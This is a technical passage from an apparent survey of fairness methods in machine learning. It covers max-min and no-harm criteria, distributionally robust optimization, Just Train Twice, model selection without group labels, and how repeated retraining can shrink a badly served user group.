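The economist John Harsanyi proposed maximizing average welfare instead, while recognizing that benefits have diminishing returns. An improvement then counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off, but it doesn't have absolute priority. One simple version assumes that harm grows with the square of a group's error and minimizes

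α₁R₁² + α₂R₂² + … + α_K R_K²

With errors in percent, model D scores 34 and model E scores 785, so this rule selects model D. The three speech recognizers in the introduction score 200 for model A, 119 for B and 225 for C, so the rule selects model B, as max-min does. The two approaches differ most when a small gain for the worst-off would impose large losses on many others. A drawback of Harsanyi's approach is that a very small group still counts for little, however badly the system serves it.

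The chi-square method is closer to Harsanyi's alternative than its Rawlsian motivation suggests, because it gives larger losses more weight without giving the largest one absolute priority. CVaR also falls between Rawls's and Harsanyi's positions, and the minimum share α determines how risk-averse it is.

Another objection is that worst-case comparisons often end in ties. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) gives an example from TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. Scoring each system in a 2021 task by its single worst result left 83% of the entries tied.

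#### Where Hashimoto and colleagues advise against their method

Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach "unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications" such as decisions about loans, criminality and admissions. Their first reason is that fairness is partly a question of causes, and a method that uses only losses cannot identify causes. Their second is that the groups the method protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered historical and social bias.

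Later researchers have nonetheless tested such methods mostly on records of this kind, including COMPAS, law school admissions and German credit data. Their results are useful for comparing algorithms, but higher worst-group accuracy on COMPAS is not a reason to use one of these methods in court.

#### Replies in defense of max-min

The usual alternative to max-min is parity, which a developer can achieve by making people worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues that examined methods meant to make image classifiers find true cases equally often in every group. Most of the methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases, on average, in every group. A developer using max-min fairness has no reason to do this, because a higher worst-group error always counts against a model.

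Methods for unrecorded groups cannot fully rely on this defense, because they minimize an upper bound on worst-group risk instead of the risk itself. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the chi-square method the true minimum group share on law school data. The method predicted a value close to 0.5 for almost everyone, which is roughly what one would expect below the critical share. The gap in squared error between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 0.073 with average-loss training to 0.001, but the worst group's error rose from 0.198 to 0.250, the same levelling down that critics find in parity methods.

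Another reply is that max-min can protect groups that are not listed in any law. Discrimination law usually lists protected traits, such as race and sex. These lists don't include people whose dialect words were rare in a speech recognizer's training data, but CVaR limits these people's average loss if they make up a large enough share of users.

Altham objects to this same breadth, because a method that covers every large group will cover some that have no special claim to extra weight. For this reason, the case for max-min is much stronger for speech recognition than for lending. Anyone who speaks clearly to a speech recognizer and is still misunderstood has a reasonable complaint, whatever their background. But people compete for loans, so giving extra weight to a group without a claim can disadvantage a group that has one.

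### Fairness without harm

Recent work adds a condition that max-min lacks, which is that no group may end up worse off than under average-loss training. If h is the new model and h_ERM is the average-loss model, then for every group k:

R_k(h) ≤ R_k(h_ERM)

Model B in the introduction fails this test because it raises the majority's error from 5% to 10%. Under the test, each group is entitled to do at least as well as it does under average-loss training. A defender of max-min could object that the majority's low error came partly from neglecting the minority. The test also uses the same labels and losses as before, so a model could pass it while predicting cost instead of medical need.

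Wang, Li and colleagues use a weaker standard in their method, VFair, which makes individual losses as similar as possible without raising the average loss. A particular group's loss could still rise. On the law school data, VFair lowered the worst group's squared error from 0.198 to 0.191 and left the average almost unchanged. The gains in accuracy were limited, because losses can become more similar without changing which predictions are right.

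#### The NH-Fair benchmark

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares average-loss training with 13 alternatives on seven image data sets. For this benchmark, called NH-Fair, the researchers searched for the best settings for every method on every data set, including average-loss training, which was often poorly tuned in earlier comparisons. The search took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The researchers used group labels to choose among the trained models.

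The table compares average-loss training with group DRO and with RandAugment, which randomly changes the training images and does not use group labels in training. Scores are accuracy in percent, or AUC × 100 for the medical data sets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k.

| Data set and groups | Worst group: average-loss | Worst group: group DRO | Worst group: RandAugment | Gap: average-loss | Gap: RandAugment |
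|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 83.76 | 83.50 | 83.89 | 6.76 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace, race | 91.78 | 91.41 | 92.19 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| FairFace, gender | 66.34 | 65.22 | 67.69 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Facet, gender | 64.25 | 64.07 | 64.94 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000, age | 84.67 | 83.98 | 84.67 | 4.11 | 4.99 |
| Fitz17k, skin type | 88.39 | 90.06 | 90.15 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds, background | 84.20 | 84.45 | 84.52 | 2.87 | 3.14 |

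Group DRO left both groups worse off on five of the seven data sets, even though it had the group labels. The harm to the worst group was small, about one point or less, but so was the benefit on most of the others. RandAugment was the only method that passed the no-harm test on all seven. Tan, Hu and Zhang report that it consistently improved parity, but the gap between groups widened on five data sets because the better-served group gained more. By the max-min standard, that is still an improvement, or at worst a tie.

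Waterbirds may make methods look better than they are. One method that retrains only a network's last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.2% to 89.1%, but left it at 83.8% on CelebA. An artificial link between birds and backgrounds may be easier to remove than a difference between groups of people.

General-purpose models that process both images and text did not solve the problem either, though newer models have since replaced the ones in the benchmark. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 80.5% on the worst group when recognizing wavy hair in CelebA, lower than a model trained to minimize average loss. Larger models were not reliably fairer. The largest version of LLaVA-1.6 was 2.6 points more accurate on average than the smallest, but its average gap between groups was 7.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the smallest.

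#### No-harm methods with and without group labels

If a developer knows users' groups, it can come close to guaranteeing no harm. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a separate model for each group and compare it with the average-loss model on validation data. Each group then gets whichever model served it better. On the validation data, no group can do worse than it would with the average-loss model, though it might on new data. The method requires the developer to know each person's group in training, validation and use.

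Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, try to do without recorded groups. Their method, DAFH, trains a small neural network that assigns people to groups based on their inputs, along with a separate classifier for each group. It aims to meet two conditions:

- Rationality: each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as one classifier trained on everyone.
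- Envy-freeness: no group would get better accuracy from another group's classifier.

Left to itself, the network tended to put most people in one group, so the researchers added a penalty for unequal group sizes.

They tested DAFH on five data sets, including Adult, German credit and two sets of COMPAS records. With two groups, it was 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a single classifier. On the German data, it classified 74.2% of people correctly, compared with 70.7% for a single classifier and 65.9% for separate classifiers for men and women. Between 87% and 98% of people in the test data got a prediction at least as good as any of the other classifiers would have given them. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers reported the settings that gave the best no-harm results and described no separate validation data.

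The no-harm conditions apply to the groups that DAFH creates, which may not match the groups that users belong to. Suppose DAFH divides 200 people into two groups of 100, each with 10 members of an unrecorded minority. In each group, the new classifier reduces errors among the other 90 people from 15 to 8 but raises errors among the minority from 2 to 4. Total errors fall from 17 to 12 in both groups, so each group is better off, but the minority's error rate doubles from 20% to 40%.

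Cai and colleagues prove that if DAFH learns groups that match the hidden trait, it can do at least as well as a division by that trait on their combined measure of the two conditions. This requires the trait to be computable from the inputs, much like the computationally identifiable groups of Lahoti and colleagues. On one set of COMPAS records, the learned groups partly followed demographic lines, with non-white men under 45 concentrated in one group and non-white women aged 25 to 45 in the other. If the inputs contain no information about the trait, as in the example of the 200 people, DAFH cannot learn matching groups, and a developer without group labels would not see the minority's errors double.

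## Choosing a model without group labels for validation

A developer who can't see a group's errors can't use them to choose between models. Yet every training method requires the developer to decide when to stop training, how strongly to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely (regularization), and how much extra weight to give high-loss examples. A method may train without group labels but still use them to make these decisions. In that case, its published accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will work for a system whose user groups aren't recorded.

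Average accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy because a small group barely affects it. CVaR computed from validation errors has the same weakness, because it usually ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Lahoti and colleagues chose the settings of adversarially reweighted learning by overall performance despite this risk, but many other researchers have used group labels to choose theirs.

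### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method, JTT, with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary average-loss model for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second model in which each example from the error set appears λ times per epoch and every other example appears once.

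The first model's training has to stop early, because a model trained for too long could classify every training example correctly and leave the error set empty. On the Waterbirds photographs, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, while much shorter or longer training lowered the final model's worst-group accuracy. With λ = 1, the method is the same as average-loss training.

The researchers tested JTT on Waterbirds, the CelebA portraits, the online comments and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the data often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent:

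| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over average-loss training, closing about three-quarters of the gap to group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best method's.

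The makeup of the error set explains much of JTT's gain. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the error set, which contains 87.5% of all the waterbird-on-land training images. In MultiNLI, the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% of the training set to 2.2% of the error set, and JTT helped less. Replacing each Waterbirds example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than which individual examples the set contained.

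### The same methods without labeled validation data

Liu and colleagues chose the settings behind all these results by worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data. They then repeated the choice using average accuracy. The comparison includes Learning from Failure, a similar method that trains two models side by side and gives the second more of the examples that the first, deliberately biased model finds hard. The table again shows worst-group accuracy in percent:

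| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than average-loss training tuned with group labels (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and more training epochs. Group DRO had failed on CelebA under the same conditions.

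Labeled validation data can help ordinary training just as much. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists a result by Bardenhagen and colleagues for average-loss training that used group labels only to choose the model. It reached 86.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, the same as JTT, and 77.8% on the worst CelebA group, about three points less than JTT. Liu and colleagues also tuned their average-loss models with labels but got much lower figures, so the result must depend on which settings a developer tries. Still, some of the improvement attributed to JTT's second round of training probably came from using the labels.

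### Why CVaR keeps changing its target

JTT collects its error set once, while CVaR training reselects the α fraction of examples with the highest losses at every step. As the model improves on those examples, their losses fall and other examples replace them, so a group may lose its extra weight before the model has learned to serve it well.

Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR selected, using the α that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds (α = 20%), the share of selected examples that were waterbirds on land fluctuated between 1% and 10%. At some points CVaR gave extra weight to only 20% of that group, while JTT's fixed set included nearly 90% of it. On CelebA the best α was 0.85%, close to blond men's share of the training data, but CVaR still selected only 13% of the blond men because most of the highest-loss examples were of other people.

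The researchers also made JTT behave more like CVaR by recomputing its error set during the second round of training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they did this every 10 epochs and 72.1% every 20, but 86.8% every 30 and 88.6% every 50. They retuned the settings each time, so poor settings probably don't explain the lower accuracy. On this dataset, the error set could change during training, but the model needed to train for a long time on the same examples between updates.

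### How small a labeled sample can be

A developer may be able to get labels for a small sample, for instance by asking volunteers under the legal exceptions for bias testing. Liu and colleagues tested how small it could be by tuning JTT on a fraction of the usual validation data:

| Validation data used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
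| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The drop in the last row is on Waterbirds, although the caption in *Just Train Twice* attributes it to CelebA. A twentieth of the validation data is about 60 images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA. The 60 Waterbirds images are split among four groups, so the smallest group has at most 15. If the true accuracy on that group is 87%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at least about nine percentage points.

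With too little data, using group labels to choose a model can make the choice worse. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tests this on simulated data where the model with the lowest total loss is not the best for the worst group. With 26,000 training examples per run, tuning for worst-group loss lowered it. With 260, the estimates were so noisy that tuning for worst-group loss could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss.

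Estimates of worst-group accuracy are also less reliable when there are more groups, because the lowest of many noisy accuracies may be low by chance. In tests with many groups from *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a set of image benchmarks, choosing a model by the average accuracy of its three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy on new images than choosing by the single worst group. In one of the more varied settings, even plain average accuracy was a slightly better guide than worst-group accuracy.

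Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even a small labeled sample requires someone to know which trait to label.

### Using the worst outcome class instead

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. When they had no group labels at all, they chose models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever outcome the model predicts worst, such as "blond" in CelebA. A developer can always compute this for a classifier because the outcome labels are known.

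The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy a developer loses by using different rules to decide when to stop training, compared with a developer who can see every group's accuracy. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and the last column is an average over six datasets.

| Rule for choosing the model | CelebA | CheXpert | Online comments | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
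| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy recovered most of the worst-group accuracy lost by choosing on overall accuracy. However, high worst-class accuracy doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy. A class's accuracy is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by group size, so the worst group can't do better than the worst class and may do much worse. About 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training data are men. If a model recognized blond hair in 90% of the women and 40% of the men, its accuracy on the blond class would still be 87%.

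The rule, like balancing the outcomes, probably works well on these benchmarks because their worst groups tend to belong to a neglected class. A speech recognizer produces sentences rather than choosing from a short list of classes, so it has no worst class in this sense.

Even with a better selection rule, JTT did only slightly better on average than average-loss training. When models were selected by worst-class accuracy, without any group labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy averaged 60.1% over the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for average-loss training and 57.8% for CVaR. On CelebA, MultiNLI and the online comments, JTT did worse than average-loss training. Classifier retraining, which doesn't look for hidden groups, averaged 66.1%. It trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only the last layer on data balanced between the outcomes.

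Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their positive predictions were wrong. In medical diagnosis, a developer who selects a model only by accuracy may therefore reduce one harm but cause another, such as more false alarms.

### Using a learned adversary

Instead of relying on outcome classes, a developer can train a second model to find the data on which each candidate does badly. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for text with a method called P-DRO. Their adversary is a language model that assigns a probability to each example. It begins as a model of the training data, q₀, and shifts during training toward examples on which the classifier has a high loss. The researchers save a copy q at regular intervals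 and score every candidate classifier on the validation data against all the copies:

score = the highest value, over all saved copies q, of the average of [q(x, y) / q₀(x, y)] · ℓ(x, y)

The ratio is the example's weight, w, and the developer keeps the classifier with the lowest score. An adversary could give nearly all the weight to a few odd examples, so the researchers discard any copy of it whose estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data exceeds log 10. This divergence is the average of log w under the reweighted distribution. If an adversary puts all its weight on a group with share s, each member has weight 1/s and the divergence is log(1/s). The limit therefore allows this only for groups that make up at least 10% of the data, which reintroduces the minimum group share.

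They tested the rule on movie reviews, adding the word "so" and a comma to the start of 95% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. A classifier could learn to treat "so" as a sign of a negative review. When they stopped training at the highest average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Using the adversaries' scores to decide when to stop raised it to 31%, compared with 51% using the true groups. When they chose the other settings by the adversaries' scores, worst-group accuracy was 36%, compared with 31% using average accuracy and 38% using the true groups, but the results varied by more than 10 points between runs.

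A second test used tweets labeled as hateful, offensive or neither, and a larger set with similar categories. Here the groups combined the label with the writer's dialect, which the researchers inferred with another classifier. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with and without group labels in the validation data:

| Method | 25,000 tweets, no labels | 25,000 tweets, labels | 100,000 tweets, no labels | 100,000 tweets, labels |
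|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 53.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| P-DRO | 69.1 | 63.1 | 30.3 | 47.6 |

Group DRO, which also used group labels in training, reached 74.5% and 55.2%. P-DRO was clearly better than average-loss training in all four comparisons. On the larger set, though, using group labels for validation improved average-loss training more than switching to P-DRO without labels did. On the smaller set, P-DRO did better without the labels than with them, perhaps because some of the 12 groups had too few tweets for a reliable estimate.

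### Grouping examples by a biased model's predictions

Tsirigotis and colleagues use a deliberately simple model in place of the missing group labels. They train a network on unlabeled images, then fit a linear classifier that predicts the outcome from the network's output. Such a simple classifier tends to learn the easiest pattern, such as "water in the background means waterbird", and so to mistake many landbirds over water for waterbirds.

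The developer sorts the validation data into cells by true outcome and by this biased prediction. Landbirds over water tend to fall into the cell "landbird, predicted waterbird". The developer then chooses the model with the highest accuracy, either averaged over the cells or in the worst cell. K outcomes give K² cells, and the developer can fill them without group labels.

The biased predictions also guide the training. While the main model is learning, its score for each outcome y gets an extra term:

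adjusted score = h(x)_y + η · log P(y | biased prediction)

P is the proportion of examples with that biased prediction whose true outcome is y, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The extra term already accounts for what can be predicted from the background, so the model's score h has to capture the rest. When the model is put to use, the developer drops the extra term and predicts from h alone.

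Without any group labels, this method reached 86.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 86.5% on the worst CelebA group. MaskTune, the best earlier method without group labels that Tsirigotis and colleagues list, reached 86.4% and 78.0%. They give 72.6% and 47.2% for average-loss training without group labels, but Liu and colleagues got the same figures by tuning with group labels, so the true baseline may be lower.

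How well the cells work depends on the biased model. On a set of corrupted photographs, the correlation between the validation score and the true group-balanced accuracy was 0.82. It fell to 0.69 when the researchers trained the biased network on the outcome labels from the start. A network trained this way may learn every training example, including the exceptions. The cells for its mistakes are then empty, and the score is just ordinary accuracy.

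*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also chooses models by their accuracy on inferred groups. It stops adding rounds of training when accuracy on the worst inferred group drops by more than sampling error would explain. On one image dataset, ranking model versions by inferred groups matched the ranking by true groups less closely, but the chosen version still reached 93.7% accuracy on the true worst group.

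Choosing a model without group labels can also reduce accuracy for the worst-served group. In an experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a rule that set the strength of a training adjustment without group labels raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. The paper advises leaving the adjustment off unless the developer has a labeled audit set or has fixed a separate requirement in advance, and says that anyone aiming for worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a justified substitute.

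### When a combination is missing from the data

Tsirigotis and colleagues also object that earlier methods assume every combination of outcome and hidden trait appears in the training data. For example, JTT can repeat a photograph of a waterbird on land only if the training data include one. Real data have so many attributes that no finite sample can contain every combination.

They tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding colored objects. The task was to name the object's shape. Every shape and every color appeared in training, but each shape appeared in only some of the colors. The test images covered all the combinations equally. The table shows average accuracy over the combinations in percent:

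| Colors per shape in training | Test images with a familiar combination | Average-loss training | JTT | Group DRO | Tsirigotis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 98.1 |

JTT and group DRO scored about as high as a model that names the shape correctly in every combination seen in training and in almost none of the new ones. Group labels for the validation data couldn't have helped, because that data also lacked the new combinations.

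The new method did much better, but the researchers attribute the improvement to its initial training on unlabeled images rather than to its adjustment for biased predictions. This suggests that a developer who expects some combinations to be missing from the training data should look for a better starting model before a better weighting scheme. In speech recognition, for example, the training data might include a minority accent only in clear recordings and never over a poor phone line.

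### LEIA and three levels of group information

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation*, tested their method, LEIA, with three amounts of group information. LEIA trains an ordinary model on 80% of the training data and freezes it. It then weights each of the remaining examples in proportion to exp(γℓ), so that high losses count far more, and looks for the few directions in the model's internal representation along which the heavily weighted examples vary most. Finally, it learns a small correction to the model's scores that can use only those directions:

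corrected scores = original scores + AᵀVᵀz(x)

Here z(x) is the model's internal representation of the input, V contains the chosen directions, and A is the only part that LEIA learns. On Waterbirds, A had at most 32 parameters, compared with the 23.5 million that JTT adjusts in its second round. Because LEIA learns so few parameters, it also had less to tune. Once V contained enough directions, changing how many it contained altered worst-group accuracy by less than one point.

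The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, when the validation data has no group labels and when it has complete group labels. Without group labels, the researchers chose the model by its worst-class accuracy.

| Data set | Average-loss, no labels | JTT, no labels | LEIA, no labels | JTT, complete labels | LEIA, complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
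| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| Online comments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 60.4 | 75.3 | 60.4 | 75.2 |

Without the labels, LEIA dropped by at most 2.2 points and JTT by as much as 33. The JTT comparison is rough because most of JTT's figures with complete labels come from the original paper, while those without labels come from a later benchmark that ran its own search for settings.

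A developer may have labels for some groups but not others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group DRO can then leave an unlabeled group worse off than average-loss training would. The average-loss model has the lowest weighted average of the group risks, so if group DRO picks a different model when every group is labeled, at least one group is normally worse off under it. Now suppose that group's labels are missing. Group DRO may still pick the same model. If it instead finds one that is better for the worst of the remaining groups, the unlabeled group's risk must be at least as high as before, because otherwise group DRO would have picked that model when every group was labeled. In both cases, the unlabeled group does worse than under average-loss training, unless the average-loss model is already among the best for the labeled groups.

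To test partial information, the researchers tuned every method using one known trait and then measured the worst group over all the recorded traits:

| Data set and known trait | Average-loss | JTT | Group DRO | LEIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, race | 41.7 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Comments mentioning Black people | 48.0 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
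| Comments mentioning LGBTQ people | 48.0 | 57.7 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Comments mentioning Muslims | 48.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.2 |

Group DRO beat average-loss training in every row, so the harm in the proof did not occur here. Labels for one trait can evidently help people with another. Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer with more weight on poorly predicted examples, did show this harm. When tuned on comments that mention one group, it scored only about 38% on the worst group overall, ten points below average-loss training, though its results varied widely between runs. The figures for online comments are not comparable with those in the previous table, because average-loss training scores 63.2% there and 48.0% here.

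### Planted correlations and real user groups

Most of these results come from datasets in which a background, a word or a person's gender happens to correlate with the outcome. Newer work still relies on such datasets. For example, *Rank2Replace* (2026) chooses its models without group labels, using accuracy averaged over the classes plus a similar measure, but tests them on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other photo datasets.

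A minority accent doesn't predict which words a person will say, but the training data contain too little speech in that accent. Yang and colleagues call this attribute imbalance and distinguish it from three other problems: spurious correlation, where a trait predicts the outcome in training but not in use; class imbalance, where an outcome is rare; and attribute generalization, where a trait is missing from the training data. Without group labels, existing methods consistently helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance, but they did little for attribute imbalance and made attribute generalization worse.

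Two of the 12 datasets had attribute imbalance and no other shift. On MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, average-loss training reached 68.6% on the worst group, and the best of 16 alternatives reached 68.7%. On MultiNLI, the figures were 66.4% and 66.8%. Retraining the last layer on balanced outcomes added an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but nothing under attribute imbalance. More encouragingly, LEIA gained 3.3 points over average-loss training on MultiNLI without labels, though this was its smallest gain on the five datasets.

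*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* includes two tests without planted groups. On its satellite images, JTT (31.8%), CVaR (31.0%) and group DRO (30.4%) were less accurate on the worst region than average-loss training (32.4%). On tissue slides from hospitals missing from the training data, average-loss training detected tumors with 70.6% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for JTT and 66.8% for CVaR. The test data came from later years or new hospitals, so part of the failure may come from conditions missing from the training data, and no choice of weights or validation rule could have supplied them.

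## Groups that shrink, grow or change after deployment

When a company retrains a speech recognizer on recordings of its remaining users, a badly served group can shrink from one version to the next until it falls below the minimum share and loses the guarantee. A company that doesn't record its users' accents would not see this happen.

### The retention model

Hashimoto and colleagues describe this loop with a simple model. In each round, group k has an expected number of users λ_k. A fraction ν(R_k) of them stay, where R_k is the group's risk and the retention function ν falls as risk rises. Then b_k new users from the group arrive, and the developer retrains the model on everyone present:

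next λ_k = λ_k · ν(R_k) + b_k

If a group's risk stays constant, its size settles where arrivals balance departures, at b_k / (1 − ν(R_k)). As an illustration, suppose that retention equals one minus the error rate and that two groups each gain 1,000 new users per round. The first group, with a 10% error rate, settles at 10,000 users, and the second, with a 30% error rate, settles at about 3,300. The second group supplies half of the new users but makes up only a quarter of all users, so average-loss training gives its errors less weight in the next round, which may raise its error rate further.

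### Why equal treatment may not last

The two groups can start out equal, as in one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, where the model has to choose a single number. Half of the users have the value −1 and half have the value 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the chosen number. Average-loss training chooses the mean, 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. Retention is e^(−loss), so 37% of each group stay, and equal numbers of new users replace those who leave. The group sizes and the chosen number stay the same as long as the groups are exactly equal.

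Now suppose that by chance the group at 1 makes up 51% of users. The mean moves to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to 0.96 and raises the other's to 1.04. Retention becomes 38.3% for the larger group and 35.3% for the smaller one, and after the next arrivals the larger group makes up 51.1% of users. At first, its lead grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the model's choice approaches the larger group's value. That group then keeps almost all its users each round, while the other has a loss of nearly 4 and keeps about 2%.

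Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of instability. It applies to K equally large groups with the same risk R and to losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Equal treatment is unstable under average-loss training if

ρ > K · (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

Here ρ measures how strongly a small change in the groups' shares affects their risks once the developer has retrained the model, and −ν′(R) is the rate at which retention falls as risk rises. In the example, the slopes of the two groups' losses at 0 are 2 and −2, and the curvature of the average loss is 2. Dividing the sum of the squared slopes by the curvature gives ρ = (2² + (−2)²)/2 = 4. The right-hand side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4, which is less than ρ, so equal treatment is unstable.

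More patient users may only slow the growth of the larger group's lead. If retention in this example were 1 − c × loss, the threshold would be 2 for any c, still below 4, and the lead would grow by 10% per round with c = 0.1 and by 1% with c = 0.01. Rapid turnover can help. With retention of e^(−2 × loss), the threshold is 6.4 and equal treatment is stable, because 86% of users leave each round and equal numbers of newcomers from the two groups replace them.

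If the loss is distance instead of squared distance, average-loss training chooses the median, and even the smallest majority moves the model all the way to its own value. No retention function can then make equal treatment stable. In a simulation with three groups at the corners of a triangle, average-loss training was stable only at the corners, where one group dominates, while DRO was stable only at the center.

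### What it takes to stay above the floor

DRO puts a ceiling on the risk of every group whose share is above the minimum, α. Hashimoto and colleagues work out how low a group's risk must be to keep its share above α in the next round as well. Write a_k for the group's share of new arrivals and ν_max for an upper limit on any group's retention. The group's current share and its arrival share must both exceed α, and the total number of users must be no higher than total arrivals divided by 1 − ν_max. The group then stays above the floor if

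ν(R_k) ≥ 1 − (1 − ν_max) · a_k / α

Suppose again that retention equals one minus the error rate, with a maximum retention of 0.9, a floor of 10% and an arrival share of 15%. The group's retention must be at least 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.85, so its error can be at most 15%.

This limit is close to exact. If 1,000 new users arrive each round and 150 of them belong to the group, the group settles at 1,000 members when its error is 15%. If everyone else has a 10% error, the other 850 arrivals per round sustain 8,500 users, and the group's share is 10.5%. If the group's error rises to 16%, its share falls to 9.9%.

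The requirement on arrivals matters because a group with only 5% of new arrivals will fall below a 10% floor even if the system serves everybody equally well. The group could make up 10% of users only if its error were less than half of everyone else's, and training for the worst-served group gives no reason to expect that.

A group can also fall below the floor because the system improves for other groups. If the majority's error drops from 10% to 5% while the minority's stays at 15%, the majority grows to 17,000 users and the minority's share falls to 5.6%. In the formula, maximum retention rises to 0.95, which cuts the error permitted for the minority from 15% to 7.5%.

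A developer who can't measure the group's error has to show that the DRO ceiling is at most 15%, which is much harder. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that their condition is "hard to verify in practice". If each prediction is scored as either right or wrong, the example can't satisfy the condition, because a maximum retention of 0.9 implies an overall error of at least 10%, which puts the ceiling for a group with a 10% share at 100%. The condition could hold if the developer averaged each user's errors first and people within a group had similar error rates. The developer would still need to know the retention function and the group's share of arrivals, which is unknown for an unrecorded group.

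### The simulated task

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated classification task with two groups. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and its retention rate equaled the model's accuracy on that group. One straight boundary classified both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only half the time on the other.

Average-loss training served both groups well at first. Random variation then left one group slightly smaller, and in most runs its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. By round 500, almost none of the data came from that group. With DRO and a minimum share of 20%, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

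When the researchers varied the balance between the groups, DRO classified 75% of the minority correctly even when the minority made up only 1% of the data. The guarantee does not cover a group that small. DRO probably did well because this task has a boundary that suits both groups, so the model could classify the minority well while losing little accuracy on the majority.

### The autocomplete study

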